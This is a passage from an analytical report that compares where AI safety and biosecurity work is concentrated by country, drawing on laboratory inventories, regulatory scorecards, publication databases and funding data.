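National rules also affect how many laboratories a country needs. The WHO puts the virus that causes Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, a tick-borne disease, in its highest risk group. Garbuglia and colleagues report that Germany, France and Britain recommend BSL-4 (maximum containment) conditions for diagnosing the disease, while the United States and South Africa allow BSL-3 and Bulgaria and Turkey recommend BSL-2. A country without a BSL-4 laboratory may therefore still handle such viruses.

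### BSL-3 laboratories

BSL-3 laboratories are far more numerous, and many never publish anything. In *Mapping Biosafety Level-3 Laboratories by Publications*, Schuerger, Abdulla and Puglisi (2022) looked for the ones that do. They worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University centre that also appears in McAleese's table of AI safety organisations. They searched the full text of about two million English-language biomedical articles from 2006 to 2021 for phrases such as "BSL-3" or "biosafety level 3", then read the methods of each matching paper to identify the laboratory that had done the work.

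The inventory lists 148 institutions in the United States and 69 in China, followed by India with 18 and Germany and Spain with 17 each. The text refers to 58 locations, but the appendix lists 57, and other writers have repeated the lower number. The appendix omits Russia, which has four institutions according to the text. With Russia included, the total is 435 institutions, 34 per cent of them American and 16 per cent Chinese.

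| Source | Unit | Total | Countries or territories | US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuerger and colleagues | Institutions with BSL-3 work published in English | 435 | 58 | 34% |
| Muluneh and colleagues, in Garbuglia and colleagues | BSL-3 laboratories | 3,515 | 149 | 47% |

The totals differ mostly because the first row counts institutions, while Muluneh counts laboratories. A large American university may have a dozen BSL-3 laboratories and still count once in the first row. Muluneh's 47.1 per cent implies about 1,650 American laboratories, or 11 for every American institution that Schuerger and colleagues found. That is plausible, since federal auditors had earlier counted more than 1,300 BSL-3 laboratories registered to work with "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the US government controls most strictly. Registration is compulsory only for those agents, so the true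 American number could be higher still.

The countries also differ because many BSL-3 laboratories diagnose tuberculosis and other diseases for a health ministry and have no reason to write papers. Schuerger and colleagues give examples in Kyrgyzstan and Georgia that American agencies helped to set up, but neither country is on their list. They found five institutions in Brazil, while *The Role of BSL-3 Laboratories in Pandemic Preparedness* (Vinhas, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of Brazilian BSL-3 laboratories at 13. Twelve of these came from a health ministry programme that began in 2002 with a focus on tuberculosis, and those laboratories did only diagnostic work during the COVID-19 pandemic. The one in Bahia did not fully return to research until 2023.

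Britain is the oddest case, with only five institutions in the CSET list, fewer than Belgium, but 17.2 per cent of the world's BSL-3 laboratories, or about 600, in the Global Research summary of Muluneh's map. If that figure is right, it almost certainly comes from an official tally of individual laboratories. The same summary reports that Muluneh and colleagues had detailed information on location and pathogens for only 955 of their 3,515 laboratories. The other 2,560 are very unlikely to have been found one by one, so the map may combine complete official totals for some countries with only search results for others.

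In the group's related study, *Mapping Veterinary Microbiology Laboratories in the World for Enhanced Infectious Disease Surveillance*, Sims, Goshu Muluneh and colleagues (2025) searched for terms such as "ABSL-3", the animal version of BSL-3, and copied each laboratory's coordinates from Google Maps by hand. They found veterinary laboratories concentrated in Europe and the United States, with few in Africa or South America, but warned that the results were preliminary. English search terms would tend to produce that pattern even if the laboratories were more evenly spread.

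Both BSL-3 counts probably exaggerate the American share. Schuerger and colleagues point out that US federal grants require researchers to publish openly and often to describe their methods in detail, which makes American laboratories easier to find in a database of papers. They also searched only in English, so they will have missed Chinese institutions. A map based on official records overrepresents countries that keep and publish them. Because the two methods are biased in the same direction, their agreement that the United States leads is weaker evidence than it appears, but the lead is large enough that it is probably real.

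The CSET institutions score 0.15 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a concentration equivalent to an even split among between six and seven countries. In Muluneh's BSL-3 count, the American and British shares alone contribute 0.25, equivalent to an even split among at most four. BSL-4 laboratories are less concentrated by country, with about 27 per cent of Muluneh's total in the same two countries, against 64 per cent for BSL-3. This may be partly because a government that wants a maximum-containment laboratory usually builds one or two, while a large research system can fill hundreds of ordinary high-containment rooms.

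The BSL-3+ list includes only the 21 European laboratories that call themselves BSL-3+. Vinhas and colleagues use it to write that Europe has the highest number of BSL-3 laboratories, but by either of the wider counts, the United States has far more BSL-3 capacity than any European country.

### Laboratories without rules, and rules without staff

Global BioLabs scored government rules for high-containment laboratories in the 27 countries that had or planned a BSL-4 laboratory. Its scorecards cover 18 measures of biosafety, 18 of biosecurity and five of dual-use research, meaning peaceful research that someone could misuse to cause harm. Countries earn points for having laws and other binding rules that are publicly available, but mostly not for guidelines or voluntary codes.

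King's College London scored 27 countries on biosafety, biosecurity and dual-use research. Of these, 21 scored high on biosafety, 12 on biosecurity, and only Canada on dual-use research. The table shows some of the scores.

| Country | Biosafety (of 20) | Biosecurity (of 18) | Dual-use research (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 20 | 17 | 9 |
| United States | 19 | 18 | 5 |
| United Kingdom | 18 | 17 | 5 |
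| Germany | 19 | 9 | 4 |
| China | 18 | 15 | 0 |
| Singapore | 18 | 13 | 0 |
| South Africa | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| India | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Gabon | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Gabon has a working BSL-4 laboratory and scores four points out of 48. India has two such laboratories, plans four more, and scores 11. Germany scores the same as the United States on preventing accidents but half as much on preventing theft and misuse. Even the stronger countries have gaps, as only two of the 27 countries have rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Such screening would help stop customers from buying the genes of a dangerous virus.

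The scores measure legislation and should not be used to measure expertise or good practice. Koblentz told Congress that they do not measure how well a country enforces its rules, and that they leave out stricter policies in provinces or individual laboratories. The American biosafety score is nearly perfect, yet in 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which co-publishes the national safety manual, accidentally contaminated a mild flu strain with deadly H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory, where staff discovered the mistake.

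Some countries, especially China, look stricter when guidance is counted as well as law. GAO counted both when it compared official documents from ten G20 members with American standards. It found that China, Australia and Canada had language comparable to most of the extra American precautions for high-risk agents and research. China's zero for dual-use research on the Global BioLabs scorecard therefore doesn't mean that Chinese officials have written nothing about dangerous experiments. GAO did not assess enforcement either.

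Estimates of how many countries oversee dual-use research vary for the same reason. Global BioLabs found national legislation in one of 27 countries. In the Global Health Security Index, six of the 26 countries with BSL-4 laboratories had regulations. In Muluneh's data, according to Global Research, 12 of 143 countries with BSL-3 laboratories had guidelines or training on dual-use research. All three shares are below a quarter, so most countries with such laboratories lack visible oversight of dual-use research under all three definitions.

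The United States has the most laboratories on every BSL-3 count and considerable expertise in government, but no single body has authority over all those laboratories. *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States* proposes combining regulations now held by the CDC, the National Institutes of Health, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Agriculture. It also notes that without new legislation, a regulator could only invite privately funded researchers to take part in oversight of risky experiments.

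Neither Global BioLabs nor Schuerger and colleagues counted biosafety staff, and evidence about staff is patchier than evidence about buildings. The Science for Africa Foundation says staffing is a particularly acute problem for African institutions. It cites a 2016 WHO survey of 11 countries in a network of African laboratories for dangerous pathogens, which found that only one country had national rules for designing and building BSL-3 laboratories. The foundation argues that, as a result, expertise in designing and building them has remained elsewhere. Garbuglia and colleagues report that 32 of the 34 African countries with a BSL-3 laboratory lack biosafety regulations, legislation or mandatory training requirements.

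Brazil has more experience but still relies on foreign expertise. It has no national standard specific to BSL-3 laboratories, so those who commission or certify one often use American, Canadian or Australian standards, according to Vinhas and colleagues. Only two of the 13 Brazilian laboratories have international certification. India expanded its network before it had a standard tool for assessing it, according to the 2026 editorial *Insights in biosafety and biosecurity 2024/2025*, which describes a new one. A laboratory manager in either country may still need a foreign standard or inspector to judge whether a fully equipped facility works properly.

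Europe and North America also have gaps. Garbuglia and colleagues report that several European countries have no accredited body that can audit laboratories against ISO 35001, the international standard for managing their biological risks. They also describe safety training in university laboratories as often less structured than elsewhere, with students doing work that professional technicians might do in other settings. This is a weakness for the United States as well as for poorer countries, because universities make up a large part of the American BSL-3 sector. However, this evidence is indirect and doesn't show how many trained biosafety officers American institutions lack.

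International advice on managing biological risks is concentrated too. In 2023, only two of the WHO's six regions, Europe and the Americas, seem to have had a collaborating centre for it, since King's College London recommends creating one in each of the other four. Those four regions, in Africa, Asia and the Pacific, include most of the places where governments were planning new BSL-4 laboratories.

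### Organisations, and the overlap with AI safety

Most think tanks and research institutes have no high-containment laboratory, so they need a different kind of inventory. An open online map of biosecurity organisations started with about 120 entries. Researchers from the École normale supérieure and Oxford review proposed additions against set criteria and record their decisions so that others can challenge them. Visitors can sort the entries by type (such as think tank or company), by activity, and by whether the work is technical or concerns governance. The compilers hear of new organisations through public submissions and private channels, so the map, like the AI safety directories, is more likely to include a group in their own professional circles than a ministry's biosafety unit in a country where they know nobody.

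Some organisations work on both AI and biological risks. SecureBio, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tests how much AI models know about laboratory virology and develops ways to detect new pathogens early. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, advises the British government on AI and biosecurity. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in Baltimore began with epidemics and bioterrorism and now also works on the biological uses of AI. CSET, in Washington, studies AI policy and produced the BSL-3 map. RAND has its headquarters in Santa Monica, California, but does much of its policy research near Washington and has a European branch in Cambridge, England.

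Three of these five have staff in or around Washington and Baltimore. One of the five is in London, as are King's College London and the UK AI Security Institute, which tests whether AI models can help with biological weapons. These locations fit the pattern in McAleese's non-technical table, though five well-known organisations are not a representative sample of the field. A biosecurity analyst in Washington or London can probably find AI policy specialists nearby.

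The technical sides of the two fields overlap much less geographically. The San Francisco Bay Area has at least 37 per cent of the technical AI safety staff in McAleese's count, but it has no BSL-4 laboratory, and none of these five organisations is mainly based there. American BSL-4 laboratories are in places such as Atlanta, Galveston in Texas, and Frederick in Maryland, none of which is a centre of AI safety. Boston is a partial exception, with a BSL-4 laboratory, SecureBio across the river, and some university research on AI safety. Much of the Bay Area's expertise on how AI could help someone make a biological weapon is inside the AI companies, so a map of biosecurity organisations would not show it.

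## Publication counts in both fields

Databases of published research can include people missing from directories of organisations. They also record where authors work, so analysts can count papers by country. But each database covers some languages and publishers better than others, and analysts have to decide which papers belong to the field.

### AI safety articles by country

The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of CSET, the Georgetown centre that made the BSL-3 map. ETO uses a machine-learning classifier to find AI safety articles among more than 280 million scholarly works. It counts an article towards a country if at least one author lists an employer there. The table shows the five countries with the most articles from 2019 to 2024. "Top-cited" means the most-cited 10% of each year's articles.

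| Country | Articles | Share of all articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Top-cited articles | Share of top-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 1,643 | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 916 | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 264 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 313 | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 100 | 2% |

American output grew more slowly than that of any other country in the top ten, so the six-year total overstates the American lead in 2024. If each country's output had grown at a steady rate, the United States would have gone from about 1,500 articles in 2019 to 2,500 in 2024, and China from about 460 to 2,100. India would have gone from about 65 to 1,000, enough for third place in 2024. Actual growth was less steady, but China had probably almost caught up by 2024.

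Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh has the most articles of any institution (646), followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing (588). Tsinghua leads in top-cited articles, with 145 to Carnegie Mellon's 126. That lead may not last, since Google was first on that list in ETO's original edition and Carnegie Mellon was first in the next.

These rankings differ from McAleese's headcount, in which London came second to the San Francisco Bay Area and Beijing had only 10 technical staff. No British institution is in either top ten. Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, both headquartered in Beijing, have 1,082 articles between them, compared with 1,220 for Stanford, Berkeley and Google. Both sums count some joint articles twice, and the Academy has institutes all over China, so Beijing's own total is lower. Even so, Beijing is much closer to the Bay Area in articles than in staff at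 dedicated organisations.

The ten leading countries' counts give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 0.21, equivalent to about 4.8 countries with equal counts. The United States contributes 0.14 of that and China 0.05. For top-cited articles the index is 0.24, equivalent to about 4.2 countries. Both indexes are somewhat too high because they leave out every country below tenth place.

Joint articles have the opposite effect on the index, because ETO counts an article with authors in Texas and Tokyo once for the United States and once for Japan. If American authors write 60 articles alone, British authors write 20 alone, and the two groups write 20 together, ETO's method gives the United States 80 and Britain 40, so the American share is two thirds. Splitting each joint article equally gives 70 and 30, so the American share is 70 percent. ETO's method therefore tends to lower the leading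 country's share when its authors often work with people in smaller countries.

### Why the American share fell from 40 to 21 per cent

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* put the US share of AI safety articles at 40 per cent for 2017 to 2022, and ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* put it at 30 per cent for 2018 to 2023. Both put China's share at 12 per cent.

| Period | All articles | US share | US articles | US share of top-cited | China's share of top-cited |
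|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | about 12,000 | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | about 13,500 | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 11,829 | 30% | 16% |

This apparent steep American decline is much more likely to come from a change in ETO's data than from a real drop in American publishing. Compared with the second period, the third drops 2018 and adds 2024. American output grew by 66 per cent between 2019 and 2024, so the American count should have risen, but it fell by about 1,700. For both editions to be right, American authors would have had to publish more than 4,000 articles in 2018, nearly three times the likely figure for 2019.

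Missing affiliations are probably a large part of the answer. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the Research Almanac, the online tool that displays these figures, an article with no recorded affiliation is included in the worldwide total but may be missing from the country counts. If American authors wrote 40 per cent of all articles, but the database listed affiliations for only half of each country's articles, the published American share would be 20 per cent.

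Many of the roughly 56,000 articles probably have no recorded country. The top ten countries' counts add up to 31,796, so authors in those countries appear on at most 57 per cent of the articles. Accounting for the rest would take about 26 more countries with as many articles as Japan, which is tenth with 931, but every country below Japan has fewer.

ETO's methods also changed, probably between the second and third editions. Its *Documentation* for the underlying corpus records an October 2025 update to the data sources and to the model that matches authors with organisations. One of the corpus's five sources is OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work, which was losing affiliations at about the same time. Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, checked more than 13 million journal articles. In the September 2025 version of the index, 95 per cent of articles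 from 2023 had an institution listed, but only 61 per cent of those from 2025 did. A new version released that November listed institutions for only 84 per cent of the 2023 articles, so the loss now affected years that ETO covers.

Jahn thinks that some publishers, especially Elsevier, were not passing on the information and that OpenAlex also had technical problems. It is unclear whether this affected ETO's figures, because ETO can fill gaps in OpenAlex from its other four sources, and because Jahn studied journals from commercial publishers, while a lot of AI research appears at conferences or as preprints.

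The ratio of American to Chinese articles fell from 3.3 to 2.5 and then to 1.7 across the three editions. Missing affiliations can't easily explain this fall, because they would leave the ratio unchanged if they were equally common in both countries' articles. The simplest explanation is that China's output grew faster, though American articles may also have lost more affiliations than Chinese ones. The editions are therefore reasonable evidence that the American lead over China has narrowed, but poor evidence that the American share of the field has halved. ETO calls its numbers "fuzzy estimates".

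### How definition and language affect the counts

ETO defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes work on alignment with human intentions, monitoring and control, bias, explainability, and robustness to unfamiliar or hostile inputs. A paper on keeping a self-driving car's vision system reliable in fog would probably count.

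Research on public policy is less likely to count, and ETO normally leaves out research agendas and most work on privacy. Much of what the governance organisations in Washington, London and Brussels write is therefore missing. Under this definition, Robert Bosch, the German engineering company, ranks eighth among companies, with 93 articles. Anthropic, which has more safety staff than any other company in McAleese's count, isn't in the top ten, where the lowest figure is 76.

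Even with a written definition, people disagree about individual papers. ETO staff labelled 2,806 titles and abstracts to develop the classifier. When other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of them, the two sets of labels agreed 75 per cent of the time. In testing, about 73 per cent of the articles the classifier marked as AI safety met the definition, and it found about 80 per cent of all the articles that met it. If it performs equally well on the whole corpus, roughly 15,000 of the 56,000 articles don't belong there and about 10,000 that do are missing. These errors mostly cancel out in the total, but they could distort the country shares if, say, one country produces many papers on the borderline between safety and ordinary engineering.

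The language rule more predictably lowers China's share and raises everyone else's. ETO counts only articles with an English title or abstract, so it misses work that Chinese researchers publish only in Chinese. ETO says that Chinese policies have made it hard for organisations abroad to obtain data on Chinese-language publications, and that earlier versions of its corpus covered China-based journals better. The rule doesn't explain the fall in the American share between editions, because all three were limited to English.

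Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) republishes CSET's counts of AI papers of every kind and describes them as covering work in English and Chinese. The newer version, *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), covers only articles with an English title or abstract. Anyone comparing China's figures in the two versions could mistake the missing Chinese-language papers for a drop in output.

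China's importance in the field depends heavily on what one counts. It has nearly 36 per cent of all AI papers in Hung's figures for 2025, 12 per cent of ETO's AI safety articles and about 4 per cent of the staff in McAleese's tables. Hung left out papers without a known institution, so the 36 per cent is better compared with China's 21 per cent of the credits that ETO assigns to its top ten countries. That 21 per cent is slightly too high because it ignores all the other countries. China does seem to have a smaller share of safety research than of AI research in general, as ETO also concludes, but its share of published safety research is at least three times its share of the people in the directories.

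### Safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences

ETO defines AI safety broadly, so the directories may cover the core of the field well and miss mainly people who work on neighbouring subjects. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) partly tests this. It classifies all 55,794 papers accepted between 2019 and 2026 by the main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

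The compilers gave each title and abstract to a language model, which sorted the papers into categories. Their safety category centres on frontier models and misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Fairness, explainability and the truthfulness of chatbots belong to other categories, although ETO would count a lot of that work as safety. The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent, in the safety category. The number of safety papers per year rose from nine in 2019 to 999 in 2026, even though NeurIPS had not yet taken place that year.

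The compilers searched each paper's opening page and acknowledgments for the names of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was a real connection or a passing mention. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a connection to a listed group. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text did, or 16 per cent. The compilers estimate that they missed about a tenth of affiliations, but correcting for that would add fewer than 20 papers.

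A count built from such a list would therefore miss more than four fifths of the 2026 papers, even under a fairly narrow definition of safety. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers from all years had a tie, so the share has fallen from about a third before 2026. The organisations on the list are publishing more each year, but researchers elsewhere have increased their output much faster. A directory like McAleese's would probably capture less than 16 per cent of the 2026 papers, because the 150 with a tie include some whose only tie is to a funder, most often Open Philanthropy.

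Most of the other authors probably work in ordinary university departments and company research groups, in which case adding more safety organisations to the list would help only a little. The classification doesn't record countries, so it can't show where these authors are. If they are distributed roughly like the authors in ETO's data, the directories give too much weight to the Bay Area and London and too little to Beijing, Pittsburgh and dozens of other university cities.

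Many of these authors work on safety only occasionally, so their number doesn't show that the field is six times as large as the directories suggest. Conference papers also leave out much of the dedicated organisations' work. Only nine of the 2,328 papers are about AI control, Redwood Research's main subject, and only 26 are about policy and governance, although McAleese counted nearly 500 people in non-technical work. Those people mostly publish reports, blog posts and preprints, which the classification doesn't cover.

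How much credit companies get also depends on the counting rule. Google DeepMind has at least one author on 107 of the papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. If each paper counts only for its lead organisation, DeepMind has 42, behind MATS with 48 and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, with 46. The compilers admit that their rules were more generous to Mila than to the companies. Company researchers often contribute to papers led by people elsewhere, so counting only the lead organisation would make the companies' home cities look less important.

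### Biosecurity papers in Scopus

The biosecurity figures come from a much narrower search. *Global trends in bioterrorism and biosecurity research publications (1997–2025)* (Mulakoli, Gesaka and Mbataru, 2026) covers English-language articles, reviews and conference papers in Scopus, a large commercial research database. It counts only papers that matched one of the terms "bioterrorism", "biological terrorism" or "biological warfare" and one of "biosecurity", "biosafety" or "biodefense".

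The search found 1,222 records over 29 years. The United States had 570 of them (47 per cent), the United Kingdom 66, China 52, Germany and France 37 each, and Australia 35. The concentration index for these six countries is 0.53, equivalent to fewer than two equal-sized countries. For the top six countries in ETO's AI safety data, the index is 0.27, equivalent to 3.7 equal-sized countries, so biosecurity looks about twice as concentrated.

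Four of the five institutions with the most records probably did most of their work in Maryland. The CDC in Atlanta has the most records (30), followed by the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases in Frederick, Maryland (29), the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (26), Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore (24) and the National Institutes of Health in Bethesda, Maryland (21). Pittsburgh is one of the four because its medical centre used to run the biosecurity group that is now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and the group's offices were in Baltimore.

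The list of authors is even more concentrated. Seven of the ten most prolific, including Thomas Inglesby (18 records) and Tara O'Toole, worked for the same Baltimore group. The other three, Martin Enserink, Jocelyn Kaiser and Erika Check, were reporters for *Science* and *Nature*. Mulakoli and colleagues meant to exclude news articles but evidently included some. *Science* is based in the United States and *Nature* in Britain, so their news coverage may have added a few records to both countries' totals.

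The search terms bias the count toward the United States much more than a few stray news articles could. A study of how to prevent accidents in a tuberculosis laboratory, or of how to detect the next pandemic, wouldn't appear unless it also mentioned bioterrorism or biological warfare. American officials and researchers used those words often after the 2001 anthrax attacks. Researchers in countries more concerned about natural outbreaks or laboratory accidents have less reason to use them. Requiring one of these terms did keep out many irrelevant papers, because "biosecurity" in Australia and New Zealand often means keeping pests and diseases away from farms.

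A comparison with the BSL-3 map shows how much the search terms matter. Schuerger and colleagues found about two American institutions with BSL-3 work for every Chinese one, whereas the Scopus study found 11 American papers for every Chinese one. The ratios wouldn't match exactly in any case, because the two studies count different things over different years. But both searched only in English and left out work published only in Chinese, so that restriction alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Chinese scientists publish a good deal of work with dangerous pathogens but seldom describe it in terms of bioterrorism.

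The English-only rule adds to the imbalance. Mulakoli and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed papers in other languages, as well as government reports and policy papers. Russian, Chinese and French specialists often write for their own ministries in their own languages, and an English search will miss most of that work. Mulakoli and colleagues conclude that high-income countries dominate the research and that only a few African countries, such as South Africa, Ethiopia and Kenya, contribute measurably. That is probably right, given how few laboratories and trained staff many poorer countries have, but the search is not a reliable measure of how large the gap is.

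The study also covers mostly older papers. Output peaked at 112 papers in 2004, three years after the anthrax attacks, and has been between 28 and 41 a year since 2017. At least 70 per cent of the records must therefore date from before 2017. The study doesn't break down each country's papers by year, so the American share of recent papers could be well below 47 per cent.

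## Records of who pays

Philanthropists pay for much of the AI safety research done outside companies, while governments pay for most biosecurity work. Some donors and agencies publish every grant, but AI companies publish almost nothing about what they spend on safety.

### Philanthropy for AI safety and its largest funder

Coefficient Giving, a San Francisco grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gives more to AI safety than any other philanthropic funder. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed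 $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025.

A single grant can now exceed a government institute's annual budget. The largest grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The UK AI Security Institute's annual budget is £66 million (about $88 million), although the Resolution grant probably covers several years. Redwood Research in Berkeley is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, is to receive $68 million over three.

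Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, is another large donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in grants that the fund recommended he make. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorts the recipients by subject and estimates that $29.4 million went to AI and $2.6 million to biosecurity.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, an online platform for funding charitable projects, compares the other main funders. The table combines the bulletin's figures with those for Tallinn's fund.

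| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 29 | 20–40 (all causes) |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 |

Many of the bulletin's figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* puts its total for 2025 at over $50 million across all catastrophic risks, while the bulletin lists $60 million for AI alone. The table omits Schmidt Sciences and other donors, so the shares below are probably somewhat too high.

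On these figures, 76 per cent of philanthropic money for AI safety passed through Coefficient Giving in 2025. Coefficient Giving's own total of $351 million, which may leave out policy grants, puts the share at 74 per cent. The share is expected to fall to 58 per cent in 2026, even though its spending would more than double. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration would fall from 0.60 to 0.40, equivalent to going from 1.7 equal-sized funders to 2.5.

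That fall in Coefficient Giving's share depends on money that Longview and the OpenAI Foundation may not spend in time. If both gave only what they gave in 2025, its share would rise to about 84 per cent.

Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, says that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, of which more than $200 million came from donors other than the couple behind Good Ventures. But those donors use the same staff as Good Ventures to find and assess grants, so a project that the staff overlook may get money from neither.

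Individual organisations can depend on one funder as heavily as the field does. The 2024 forum post *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* says that organisations supported by Good Ventures often got 80 per cent of their funding from it. The machine-learning conference papers described in the previous section show a similar pattern, with acknowledgements that name Open Philanthropy in 120 papers and the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, in 10.

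A long list of donors can hide some of this dependence. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters of the Berkeley research group: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, CSET and the AI Safety Fund. CSET, the Georgetown centre, began in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, supports the AI Safety Fund.

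Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that its share of funding is concentrated and that other donors could correct its blind spots. Many of its leading grantees want less than half of their money from any one source, so a dollar from another donor can allow them to accept another dollar from Good Ventures. Tallinn's fund encourages giving from other donors with matching pledges, which it pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. These pledges make up $9.7 million (28 per cent) of its 2025 round, so recipients may eventually get less than the recommended total.

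### Government and company money for AI safety

Government spending on AI safety is easiest to measure where an agency has its own budget, as the British institute does. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund open to applicants abroad. ARIA, the British agency for high-risk research, has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Adding these sums to the institute's budget would be misleading, because they cover different numbers of years and the institute runs the Alignment Project.

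The European Union supports AI research mainly through Horizon Europe, its general research programme, which has no separate account for safety. Purchases by the EU AI Office are easier to identify, such as its 2025 call for bids worth about €9 million for help in assessing risks from general-purpose models. Counting only such contracts would give far too low a figure for EU safety funding, and including every Horizon project that mentions trustworthy AI would give one far too high.

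American agencies present the same difficulty. The National Science Foundation and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, pay for work on reliable AI within much larger programmes. In 2023 the National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme on safe learning systems jointly with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, so adding its spending to theirs would count part of that money twice.

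The companies' own spending is the largest unknown. A plausible guess for the leading developers is that each safety employee costs $1 million a year in pay and overheads. At that rate, the 85 people McAleese counted at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would cost $85 million a year. The 373 people Olson estimated at four companies would cost $373 million, more than Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2025. Neither total includes the computing power that safety teams use.

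Most of this money would go to the San Francisco Bay Area and London, where these companies do most of their safety work. Leaving it out probably makes AI safety spending look more widely spread than it is.

### Public budgets for biosecurity

The US government spends far more on biosecurity than the philanthropists who specialise in it. For fiscal year 2024, before the federal cuts that began in 2025, Congress gave about $2.8 billion to three health department programmes that develop, buy and stockpile medical supplies for emergencies: the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority ($1,015 million), the Strategic National Stockpile ($980 million) and Project BioShield ($825 million). That was more than 40 times what Coefficient Giving spent on biosecurity in 2025.

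A single new federal project can cost nearly as much as a large foundation's whole biosecurity programme. SecureBio, the Massachusetts nonprofit, reports in a newsletter by Tessa and Anemone (2025), *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025*, that the president's 2026 budget included $50 million for a "Biothreat Radar" to detect new pathogens. That budget is only a request, and Congress decides what to spend. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity total for 2025 was $65 million.

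The departments of defence, homeland security and agriculture also pay for biodefence, so no single line in the budget gives the American total. Any total, American or European, also depends on whether it includes routine preparation for epidemics. The British government's 2023 Biological Security Strategy cites spending of about £1.5 billion a year, and the European Commission planned to spend €6 billion from 2022 to 2027 through HERA, its health emergency department in Brussels. Much of that money would help against an ordinary flu pandemic as well as a deliberate attack.

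Two international funds show that payer and recipient can be far apart. CEPI, a partnership based in Oslo and financed by governments and foundations, pays companies and universities in many countries to develop vaccines. It drew up a $3.5 billion plan for 2022 to 2026. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts in Washington, gives grants only for work in low- and middle-income countries. Its first two rounds awarded $885 million to projects in 75 countries.

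Analysts who counted the Pandemic Fund by the location of its office would record all of its money as American, even though, by recipient, it is one of the most widely distributed sources of funding in either field. The fund pays mainly for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers, so it does less to spread expertise in preventing deliberate misuse.

### Philanthropy for biosecurity

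Coefficient Giving's biosecurity programme is much smaller than its AI programme but has also grown fast. It gave $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Request for proposals biosecurity* (2026) had forecast more than $100 million for the whole year.

Its share of biosecurity philanthropy is harder to estimate than its share in AI safety, partly because of a gap in the data on Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit fund that aims to eliminate pandemic risks. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026) lists organisations that Sentinel Bio supports, including the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, RAND and IBBIS (a Geneva nonprofit that works on screening DNA orders), but not how much it gives them.

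Coefficient Giving and Tallinn's fund together gave about $68 million in 2025. If Sentinel Bio and all other specialist donors gave less than about $62 million combined, over half of the philanthropic money for catastrophic biological risks passed through Coefficient Giving. The July newsletter also mentions Intercept, a new $500 million fund for ending respiratory infections, which could rival Coefficient Giving in this field if it spends the money within a few years.

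The estimate also depends on a narrow definition of biosecurity. The Gates Foundation and Wellcome, which both helped to found CEPI, spend large sums on infectious disease. If that work counted as biosecurity, Coefficient Giving would be a fairly small donor.

### One year's grants by country

Tallinn's fund publishes the recipient and amount of each recommended grant but not the recipient's country. The table groups its 2025 recommendations by the country where each recipient mainly works, inferred from recipients' names, public profiles and the charities that receive the money. The AI column covers 79 of the 88 entries, leaving out three biosecurity organisations and six that work mainly on other subjects, such as fertility, longevity and forecasting. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience works on both AI and biosecurity risks, so its $565,000 appears in both columns.

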